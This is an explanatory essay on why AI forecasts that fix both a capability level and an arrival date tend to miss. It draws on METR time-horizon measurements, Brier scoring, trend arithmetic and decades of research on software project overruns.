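# Why forecasts fixing both capability level and arrival date tend to fail

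## Four ways to forecast a capability and a date

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually name a capability, meaning something AI systems will be able to do, and a date. Governments use these forecasts to plan regulation, companies to plan hiring and investment, and researchers to decide which problems are urgent. Many of the best-known forecasts are joint claims, which state that a named capability will arrive by a named date without giving a probability, as in "AI will do the work of a software engineer by 2027".

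*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, contains several forecasts that give both a capability level and a date. One was that the best score on SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real bugs in open-source software, would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score that month was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, as the commenter Aaron Staley pointed out in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The increase was roughly half the size of the one forecast.

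The forecast missed on both level and date, because the score at the end of August was ten points below the predicted 85%. An observer could measure the shortfall in points at once, but could learn the length of the delay only when a system finally scored 85%. A forecast of both level and date can also fail because progress is faster than expected. The capability then arrives early, and by the named date AI can do much more than the forecaster said.

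### Benchmarks and time horizons

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. The percentage that an AI system solves is its capability level on that measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), states that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. A forecast that looks three years ahead may therefore rely on a benchmark that saturates before the forecast date.

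The nonprofit evaluator METR proposed a measure without a built-in ceiling of 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon gauges a task's difficulty by human working time, not by how long the AI runs.

To compute it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each AI agent on every task, six times over, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The curve has the form

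P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5, the record holder in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If that more than tenfold ratio held, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of about 86 hours, or two working weeks. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had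 thought that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, which did not happen. Greenblatt meant eight hours at 50%, which is much easier to reach than eight hours at 80%.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's day of work. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses self-contained ones that a program can score. Its human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than those who know it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

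In May 2026 METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued on some capabilities, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

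### The four forms

Suppose that in December 2025, when the best models had an 80% time horizon of about half an hour on METR's tasks, a forecaster wanted to forecast progress toward an 80% horizon of eight hours. The forecast could take four forms.

| Form | Fixed in advance | Left to the forecaster | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date question | Capability | Date | When will a public model first reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours? |
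| Level question | Date | Capability level | What will be the longest 80% time horizon of any public model at the end of 2027? (Eight hours is one possible answer.) |
| Probability question | Capability and date | Probability | How likely is it that a public model will reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by the end of 2027? |
| Joint claim | Nothing | Capability and date, with no probability | The best public model will have an 80% time horizon of eight hours at the end of 2027. |

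The probability question and the joint claim name the same capability and the same date, but doing so causes trouble only in the joint claim. A forecaster who doubts that eight hours will come by 2027 can answer the probability question with 5%, and one who is nearly sure can answer 95%. A joint claim doesn't state how confident the forecaster is, so a reader has to guess whether the forecaster meant "certainly", "probably" or "this is my single best guess".

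In principle the three questions are views of one set of beliefs. Write L(t) for the longest horizon that any model has reached by date t, and T(x) for the date when a model first reaches horizon x. A record never falls, so L(t) is at least x exactly when T(x) is no later than t, and therefore

P(L(t) ≥ x) = P(T(x) ≤ t).

Someone who gave a probability for every pair of capability level and date would have answered every question about either one. Surveys rely on a modest version of this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Half were given future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that a milestone would arrive by each. The other half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the years. The survey team then fitted a complete probability curve over dates to each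 person's three points. The two wordings drew quite different answers, though they should have agreed if respondents were consistent.

### One-sided and two-sided claims

A forecast that says "by" a date can be meant in two ways. It may be one-sided, as in "at least eight hours by the end of 2027," which is also correct if the horizon is longer or arrives earlier. Or it may be two-sided, as in "eight hours at the end of 2027," which is wrong if progress is either too fast or too slow. A two-sided forecast also needs a tolerance, the margin within which it still counts as correct, because no model's horizon will be exactly eight hours.

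Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. This figure deserves some caution because it is converted from another index of AI capability, not measured directly on METR's tasks. If it is roughly right, the one-sided claim came true at least sixteen months before its deadline, while the two-sided claim is on course to miss by a wide margin. Naam also estimates that the horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are 133 and 177 times shorter, or about 12 and 9 minutes, which is still far short of eight hours.

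How much easier a one-sided claim is to satisfy depends on the forecaster's uncertainty. A prediction interval shows that uncertainty as a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra answered a level question by forecasting the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a median guess of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The range from about 15 to 40 hours is therefore a 60% prediction interval.

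The same beliefs support claims with very different chances of coming true. "At least 15 hours" has an 80% chance, and "at least 24 hours" has a 50% chance. "Within 10% of 24 hours" sounds the most expert of the three but has only about a 14% chance, assuming a bell curve fitted to Cotra's figures on a logarithmic scale.

Within two months, Cotra judged the forecast much too low. METR had estimated the 50% horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. That outcome would make "at least 24 hours" true but fall far outside the interval of 15 to 40 hours.

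One-sided claims are safer, but that does not make them better forecasts. A forecaster can make almost any one-sided claim come true by setting the bar low or the deadline late. For example, "at least one hour by 2030" was a safe forecast in 2025, but it would not have helped anyone plan. Readers therefore learn little from a count of successes alone.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring rules deal with this by grading the stated probability against the outcome. The most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 70% probability to an eight-hour horizon by the end of 2027, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it arrives in time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster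 who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Taken literally, a joint claim is a forecast of 100%, which scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 70%. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%. In general, a forecaster who believes p and states q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

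The same kind of scoring works for date and level questions if the forecaster gives probabilities across the full range of answers. The usual method, the continuous ranked probability score, in effect adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. A single best guess, such as "March 2027", can only be scored more crudely, by how many months off it was.

The score on one forecast also cannot separate skill from luck. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster's 60% prediction intervals, for example, contain the outcome about six times in ten. Checking calibration requires a long record of settled forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues note the field does not yet have for advanced AI. Cotra's interval may have been badly drawn, or it may have been one of the four in ten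 that miss even when the forecaster is well calibrated.

### "A number or a date, but never both"

Economists had a rule for such forecasts long before anyone forecast time horizons. It is usually attributed to Edgar Fiedler (1929–2003), an American business economist. SermonSearch's *Fiedler's Forecasting Rules*, a collection for preachers, lists it as rule eight for presenting a forecast: "Give them a number or give them a date ..."

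The attribution of the number-or-date rule to Fiedler is plausible but rests on secondary lists. Fiedler published a humorous article, "The Three Rs of Economic Forecasting", in 1977. *Never make forecasts, especially about the future*, an entry in Barry Popik's collection of sayings, credits the article with popularising a different joke, about how hard it is to forecast the future. *Quote*, an entry on CAUSEweb, a site for statistics teachers, traces that joke to the June 1977 issue of *Across the Board*, the Conference Board's magazine. Neither entry links the number-or-date rule to the article, and a shorter SermonSearch list of Fiedler's rules, which cites Paul Dickson's book *The Official Rules*, omits it.

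Politicians have their own version of Fiedler's rule. Michael Dukakis, running for US president in August 1988, refused to publish a detailed government spending plan and cited a warning he credited to the former British prime minister Harold Wilson, never to put a date and a number in the same sentence. That is the earliest dated use in Popik's *Never put a number and a date in the same sentence*, which adds that nobody knows when Wilson said it or whether he was the first to say it. If Fiedler's rule dates from 1977, it is the older of the two on record.

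Robert Dye, then chief economist of Comerica Bank, said in 2017 that he could forecast annual GDP growth of 2.5% and would probably be right at some point, so long as he did not say when. The maxim against giving a number and a date together is therefore advice on avoiding blame. A forecast that follows it cannot be proved wrong, but it is useless to anyone who has to act by a certain day. Taken literally, the maxim would even rule out "eight hours, in March 2027" as an answer to a question about dates. That answer needs a range or a probability, which the maxim does not include.

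### Three views of what to do instead

Forecasters who agree that unqualified claims about both a capability and its date are misleading still disagree about the remedy. Some would fix the capability and forecast the date, with a range around it. This suits a decision that depends on one event, such as when to finish a safety rule that must be ready before AI can do a particular dangerous thing. Others would fix the date and forecast the capability level, as Cotra did. Budgets and laws follow set schedules, and a forecast of the level can be checked on a known day, whereas a forecast of the date may stay unresolved for decades.

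A third group would still name capabilities and dates together, but would do so in a detailed scenario and then measure how fast events move compared with that scenario. *AI 2027* is the best-known example. Sarma and colleagues defend a related practice, in which governments use forecasts to build scenarios and prepare for several plausible ones, as defence planners do, without waiting for agreement on the odds.

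The choice among the three depends largely on factual questions. One is whether AI progress resembles a software project, where decades of records show how estimates of scope and schedule go wrong. Another is whether anyone can define a capability precisely enough to say what day it arrived. The last is whether people forecast better when the question leaves the date open or when it leaves the level open.

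## How errors in level become errors in date

On a steadily rising measure, a forecaster who misjudges the level also misjudges the dates, and the speed of the trend sets the exchange rate between the two errors. Suppose the 50% time horizon grows by b doublings a year. On a scale that counts doublings, exponential growth is a straight line:

x(t) = x₀ + b × t

If capability grows by b doublings a year and the real line runs e doublings below the forecast line, capability reaches every level e/b years later than forecast. At two doublings a year, a forecast that puts the horizon at twice its true length is one doubling too high, so its dates are six months too early.

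### Five doublings at three speeds

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in late November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Five doublings would raise that to about 154 hours, close to the 167 hours that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the retitled version of METR's original paper, counts as a month of work. Three forecasters might agree on the starting point and on exponential growth but expect doubling times of 4, 6 and 8 months.

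| Doubling time | Doublings a year (b) | Time for five doublings | Growth in 30 months | Horizon after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 20 months (July 2027) | 181 times | about 870 hours |
| 6 months | 2 | 30 months (May 2028) | 32 times | about 154 hours |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 40 months (March 2029) | 13 times | about 65 hours |

The forecast dates for reaching a month-long horizon span 20 months. For May 2028, the same forecasts give horizons ranging from less than two working weeks to more than five working months.

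Progress may have exceeded all three. If Naam's converted figure for September 2026 is right, the 80% horizon doubled nearly six times in the nine months after Claude Opus 4.5, or about once every month and a half.

An error in level produces a larger error in date when the trend is slow. In the table, an error of one doubling shifts the date by four months on the fastest trend and eight months on the slowest. An error in date produces a larger error in level when the trend is fast, so being wrong by six months means being wrong about the level by a factor of 2.8 on the fastest trend and 1.7 on the slowest. Solar panel prices follow a much slower trend, having fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). At that rate the price halves about every seven years, so a forecaster who is wrong about the price by a factor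 of two is wrong about the date by about seven years.

Arrival dates are not necessarily easier to forecast in fast-moving fields. A given level error becomes a smaller date error when the trend is faster, but in practice faster trends have come with larger level errors. Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that the typical size of a year's surprise was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in natural logarithms. Dividing the surprise by the rate converts it into time, which gives about 0.96 years for a technology improving at 10% a year and 0.80 years for one improving at 50%. A fivefold difference in speed therefore reduced the date error by only about a sixth.

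### What a gap in level costs in months

Many arguments about whether AI has "reached" a capability are about gaps in level, and dividing a gap by the rate of progress converts it into time. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for timing humans could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. It also reports that horizons on visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

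| Gap in level | Size in doublings | Cost at a 4-month doubling time | At 6 months | At 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention for human times (1.25 times) | 0.3 | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
| Systematic error in human times (2.3 times) | 1.2 | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 80% success instead of 50%, for Claude Opus 4.5 (10.7 times) | 3.4 | 14 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| Visual computer use instead of software (40 to 100 times) | 5.3 to 6.6 | 21 to 27 months | 32 to 40 months | 43 to 53 months |

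*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gave an earlier estimate of the reliability gap. It put the gap at two doublings, or 14 months at the seven-month doubling time of that period, so AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks it could do half the time 14 months before. The gap for Claude Opus 4.5 is wider, at 3.4 doublings, but growth has also been faster. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, at which 3.4 doublings take about 15 months.

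The starting point of a forecast is also uncertain. METR stresses that its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That range spans 3.5 doublings, or 15 months of progress at a 4.3-month doubling time. Models share some of this error, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable. An error that shifts every horizon equally doesn't affect forecasts of METR's published figure, but it does affect forecasts of when AI will actually be able to do a month of work.

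Converting an error in level into an error in date requires the slope of the trend near that date, which may differ from its long-run average. For example, the reanalysis distinguishes 80% success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from 80% success on a task picked at random, which is harder to achieve because some tasks are much harder than their length suggests. On a steady exponential, the stricter definition delays a one-month horizon by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. On two accelerating curves, the delay is only 11 and 14 months, because the horizon is growing faster by then. Two commenters who work on METR's estimates disputed the size of the gap, but the comparison between curves doesn't depend on its exact size.

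The amount of improvement a doubling takes can also vary with its starting point. Fithian found that the doublings below 30 minutes are the easy ones. Because they come quickly, an average growth rate would overstate how many months an error in that range shifts the forecast date.

### How much tolerance a joint claim needs

A two-sided joint claim can be plotted as a point on a chart, with time on the horizontal axis and capability level, measured in doublings, on the vertical axis. Its tolerances form a rectangle around the point that extends ε doublings above and below it and δ years to each side. Here, the claim counts as right if the actual curve passes through any part of the rectangle.

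Let E be the level error at the named date, meaning the actual level minus the forecast, in doublings. A time s later, or earlier if s is negative, the curve stands E + b × s doublings from the named level. As s runs from −δ to δ, that distance runs from E − bδ to E + bδ. The curve enters the rectangle if some part of this range lies between −ε and ε, which happens exactly when

|E| ≤ ε + bδ.

Tolerance in level and tolerance in date share a single margin of error. At two doublings a year, each month of tolerance in date equals a sixth of a doubling in level.

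If E follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the chance of a hit is 2Φ((ε + bδ)/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses b = 2 and σ = 1.5 doublings, so the actual level falls within a factor of 2.8 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

| Level tolerance (ε) | Date tolerance (δ) | ε + bδ | Chance of a hit | Chance with the level tolerance alone |
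|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a doubling (19%) | 1 month | 0.42 | 22% | 13% |
| Half a doubling (41%) | 3 months | 1.00 | 50% | 26% |
| One doubling (a factor of 2) | 5.5 months | 1.92 | 80% | 50% |

To be right four times in five, a forecaster needs a margin of about 1.92 doublings in either direction, which can be divided in any way between level and date. If the whole margin goes to level, "eight hours at the end of 2027" becomes "between about 2 and 30 hours at the end of 2027". If it all goes to date, the forecast becomes "eight hours, within eleven and a half months of the end of 2027". A forecast that sounds precise about both level and date has a small margin and will usually miss.

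A standard deviation of 1.5 doublings is not especially pessimistic. Cotra's January 2026 interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings for a forecast less than a year ahead, but seven weeks later Cotra raised the central guess by at least two doublings. That increase was more than a year's progress at the trend Cotra had started from, which was slightly under two doublings a year.

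The hit rates are approximate, and for narrow tolerances they are probably too high. The calculation assumes that the growth rate is known, that the forecast has no bias and that the curve rises smoothly. But the record rises in steps as companies release models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the measured horizon by 1.3 doublings two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. The smallest rectangle in the table is half a doubling tall, so a single release could take the record from below it to above it. Measurement is also imprecise at this scale. METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and the smallest tolerance in the table is 19%.

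### Why distant dates are vaguer and lean late

The standard deviation in that calculation grows as the forecast looks further ahead. Farmer and Lafond tested how fast by pretending to stand at past dates and forecasting the costs of their 53 technologies from the data available then, more than 6,000 times in all. They treated progress as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks that never wear off. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of change and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error in level is proportional to

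τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second comes from misjudging the growth rate, an error that repeats every year. Shocks cause most of the error over short periods, but the growth-rate error becomes larger once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. The observed squared errors grew with time in roughly this way but were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs.

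A fixed tolerance is harder to meet in a longer-range forecast. Suppose a forecast made two years ahead has a 50% chance of being right to within half a doubling in level and three months in date. Four years ahead, the chance falls to about 36% if all the error comes from shocks and 26% if it all comes from the growth rate.

Date intervals for AI also widen as the capability level rises. In the reanalysis of METR's data, the steady exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, with a 95% interval 14 months wide. It reaches a 125-year horizon in July 2032, with an interval 28 months wide. Both intervals assume that growth stays exponential.

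Overestimating the growth rate also shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same amount, because the time needed to gain D doublings is D/b, where b is the growth rate. At one, two or three doublings a year, five doublings take 60, 30 or 20 months. If a forecast assumes two a year, a shortfall of one doubling a year delays the date by 30 months, while an equal surplus brings it forward by only 10. The earlier example, with doubling times of 4, 6 and 8 months, did not show this asymmetry because it spaced the doubling times evenly instead of the rates. Durations of software projects have a similar long tail of late finishes.

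In forecasts of AI milestones, the range of likely dates extends further after the median than before it. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that matches its best engineer on any coding task and is much faster and cheaper. Their median doubling time was 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. At those speeds, five doublings take 22.5 months, with a range of 12.5 to 45. Lifland's version of their model, which extended the time-horizon trend, gave a median of 2027 and an 80% range of 2025 to 2039, which is two years before the median and twelve years after it.

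Much of that range reflects doubt about whether the doubling time will stay constant. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for each doubling to take 10% less or 10% more time than the one before. Going from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes to Lifland's median requirement of ten working years takes about 16 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, all of them together take about six years at a constant pace, three years if the pace speeds up and fourteen if it slows down. These figures leave out the other adjustments in the model.

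A change in the estimated growth rate can therefore move a distant date a long way. Cutting the expected doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings a target two doublings away forward by three months, and a target ten doublings away by fifteen. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes such a revision. Kokotajlo made that cut and also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

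By November 2026 the pace of AI progress had become hard to estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Progress that would take 30 months at the historical rate would take 15 at double speed, 23 at 1.3 times and 10 at 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027.

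The choice of past data can matter as much as random error. METR's paper gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for a one-month horizon, based on the trend since 2019. Using only the 2024 and 2025 trend, it put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, before that interval begins. ErnestScribbler later found that treating the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%. That makes the measured trend fairly solid, but it can't show that the trend will continue.

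A trend may also level off below the target, in which case the capability never arrives and no forecast date is correct. The reanalysis fitted a levelling curve to METR's data that matched the past as well as the exponential did, but almost never reached a one-month horizon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted another such curve and placed its turning point in June 2025, though measured horizons have kept rising since. It is hard to tell from early data where such a curve would flatten because, as METR points out, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

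Forecasters must rely largely on judgement to estimate the probability that a capability never arrives, and this estimate changes the rest of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that progress stalls permanently below the target. The overall median is then the date by which the capability arrives in 62.5% of the futures without a stall, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The probability of arrival never reaches 90%, however late the date, and there is no average arrival date because in some futures the capability never arrives.

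### Milestones with several parts

Many milestones require several conditions to be met at once, rather than a certain level on a single measure. An AI that does the work of a software engineer might need to finish month-long tasks, handle very large codebases, work from vague instructions, manage several connected projects and cost less than a person. If each of these five conditions is 80% likely to be met by the end of 2027, and they are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the milestone to be 80% likely, each condition would have to be about 96% likely.

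Independence is a poor assumption when the same research drives all five parts. For example, progress might have a 60% chance of being fast, making each part 95% likely, and a 40% chance of being slow, making each 57.5% likely. Each part would still have an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five would rise from 33% to 49%. If the parts always arrived together, it would be 80%. The chance of all five could also fall below 33% if the parts competed for the same money and staff, so that success with one made another less likely.

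In one of their models, Lifland and Jurkovic added up times instead of multiplying probabilities. They defined a chain of increasingly hard steps between a research benchmark and a superhuman coder, and estimated how long each step would take. In their simulation the lengths were positively correlated, so when one step was slow, the others tended to be slow too. Lifland's median estimates for the seven steps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Because each estimate has a long late tail, the median of the total would be longer than that, unless all the steps ran fast or slow together.

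Multiplying the probability of the level by the probability of the date gives the wrong answer when both belong to the same rising curve. Take the claim "eight hours at the end of 2027", again with two doublings a year and a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. There is a 26% chance that the horizon at the end of 2027 is within half a doubling of eight hours, and also a 26% chance that it passes eight hours within three months of that date. Multiplying these chances as if they were independent gives 7%. But half a doubling is three months of growth at that speed, so any curve that meets one condition meets the other, and the chance of meeting both is still 26%.

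## What software projects show about predicting scope and schedule

A software project plan is usually a joint forecast of what the software will do, when it will be ready and how much work it will take. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared thousands of these forecasts with the actual outcomes.

### How large the errors are

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) compared ten surveys from six Western countries. Between 60% and 80% of projects overran on effort or schedule, and the average overrun in effort and cost was 30–40%. In a survey of 72 American projects, 65% finished late and only 4% early. Those projects typically cost 34% more than planned but took only 22% longer, perhaps because managers spent extra money to limit delays.

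These figures are rough. None of the surveys drew a random sample, and response rates ran from 22.5% to 51.4%. Managers often reported on their own projects, which gave them a reason to understate overruns. But in a later paper, *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen (2014) put the average overrun at a similar figure, about 30%, and found little change since the 1980s.

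Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, reviewed research on time forecasts in many fields and found no general bias towards optimism. In software, forecasts for small tasks were about right on average, but projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20%. In one study of 4,000 software projects, the median overrun was around zero but the mean was 107%, because a minority of projects had very large overruns.

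Single tasks are hard to forecast even without bias. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), a blogger's summary of company task records, reports that about 30% of estimates are accurate, 68% are within a factor of two of the actual time, and 95% within a factor of four. These figures roughly fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. Developers' accuracy did not improve with practice.

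### The disputed Standish figures

Many people believe that software projects go much worse than this, largely because of the 1994 *Chaos* report by the Standish Group, an American consultancy. *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures* (Eveleens, 2009) gives its main results. 16% of projects succeeded, 31% failed and 53% were "challenged", meaning they finished late, over budget or without all the planned features. Standish put the average cost overrun of challenged projects at 189%, about six times the figure in other surveys.

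In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found several reasons to doubt Standish's figure for the average cost overrun. Standish sometimes described it as an overrun of 189% and sometimes as a cost of 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of 89%. A recalculation from Standish's own breakdown also came to about 89%. The average left out successful projects, and Standish seems to have had no category for projects that cost less than planned. Its staff also asked executives to share "failure stories", which would skew the sample toward bad projects.

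Standish's later surveys reported much lower average overruns: 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002. The industry is unlikely to have halved its overruns in two years, so the samples probably became more representative. Because Standish refused to disclose its methods, critics could show that the 1994 figure was implausible but could not prove it wrong. The figure did some harm, as when one project report excused a 146% overrun as better than the industry average.

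*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), the article that followed Eveleens's talk, applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 real projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect how well the organisations forecast. One problem is that the definition of success is one-sided, so a company can raise its success rate by padding its estimates.

### What forecasters mean and how sure they are

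Some overruns arise because forecasters and their readers understand an estimate differently. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which software developers estimated how long a task would take and then explained what they meant by the estimate. Of the developers, 37% meant the time needed if nothing unexpected happened, 27% meant the most likely time, 9% meant a time they were very unlikely to exceed, and 5% meant the median. The other 22% did not know what they meant.

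These differences change the measured overrun. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) reports on a Norwegian company where projects exceeded estimates of the most likely effort by 11% on average, while projects whose estimates included a buffer for risk used 8% less effort than estimated. Without the buffers, the second group would also have overrun by about 10%, so the two groups had forecast about equally well.

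A forecaster can avoid this confusion by giving a prediction interval, but the intervals that people give are usually too narrow. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report these results:

| Who gave the intervals | Stated confidence | Share that contained the actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Students, before a programming assignment | 98% | 57% |
| Software professionals working alone, one project | 90% | 10% |
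| The same professionals working in teams | 90% | 40% |
| Software professionals, first 10 of 30 tasks | 90% | 64% |
| The same professionals, last 10 of 30 tasks | 90% | 81% |

The students' intervals missed 43% of the time, when they should have missed only 2%. The professionals' intervals were right just 10% of the time, but all of them were for the same project. If that project had unusually bad luck, nearly all the intervals would miss, so the figure does not show that professionals are generally right only one time in ten.

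Software estimates given as intervals more typically contain the actual figure 50–70% of the time, almost regardless of the confidence requested. When researchers asked four groups for 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% intervals respectively, all four gave ranges of about the same width. People seem to choose low and high figures that feel reasonable, whatever percentage they are asked for. This makes them badly overconfident at 99% but not at 50%, and it is one reason researchers have tried fixing the range and asking how likely the time is to fall within it.

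Managers also reward narrow intervals. In one study, they read about two developers who both gave 90% intervals. The first gave wide ranges that contained the outcome 80% of the time, and the second gave narrow ranges that contained it 60% of the time. Most managers preferred the second developer and thought this developer was more skilled and knew more about the task. Another group of software professionals compared four estimates of the same job. In that group, 74% rated the developer who said "between 900 and 1,100 hours" as the most competent, and 9% chose the one who said "between 500 and 1,500 hours", although the wider range was more likely to be right. One professional explained that people would take wide intervals as "a total lack of competence".

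Feedback helps somewhat. The success rate in the last two rows of the table rose from 64% to 81% as the professionals learned after each task how long it had actually taken, but they were estimating tasks that other developers had done. In another experiment, developers who forecast and then completed their own tasks remained strongly overconfident, while outsiders who saw the same record judged the uncertainty accurately.

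Developers may also learn little from experience because they misjudge how long their own work took. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. The developers expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

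The slowdown finding is out of date, because the trial used tools from early 2025. Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026) analyses task records from Kultrix, a small Ukrainian software company, up to October 2026. Tasks took 5.6 hours on average, and about half an hour (9%) less when the person doing them had access to a large language model. The saving from using a model was probably larger, since some people with access did not use it. But access was not assigned at random, so part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks or people.

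### Why projects overrun more than they underrun

The simplest cause is that a task's duration cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. Delays can also lead to more delays, because a project that runs for an extra year has another year in which staff can leave or funding can fail. Task durations therefore have a long tail on the late side, and the most likely duration is shorter than the average.

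This matters most when a manager adds up estimates. Suppose that a task has a median duration of 10 days and the factor-of-two spread seen in company records. On a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its most likely duration is only 6.2 days and its average duration is 12.7 days. For a project of ten such tasks, one after another, the possible totals are:

| Figure used for each task | Planned total | Average overrun |
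|---|---|---|
| Most likely duration | 62 days | 106% |
| Median duration | 100 days | 27% |
| Average duration | 127 days | 0% |

If the tasks are independent, the chance of finishing within 62 days is below 1%, even though the most-likely figure for each task was correct and no one was optimistic. The 27% overrun from adding medians happens to be close to the average in the surveys, although real projects also overrun for other reasons.

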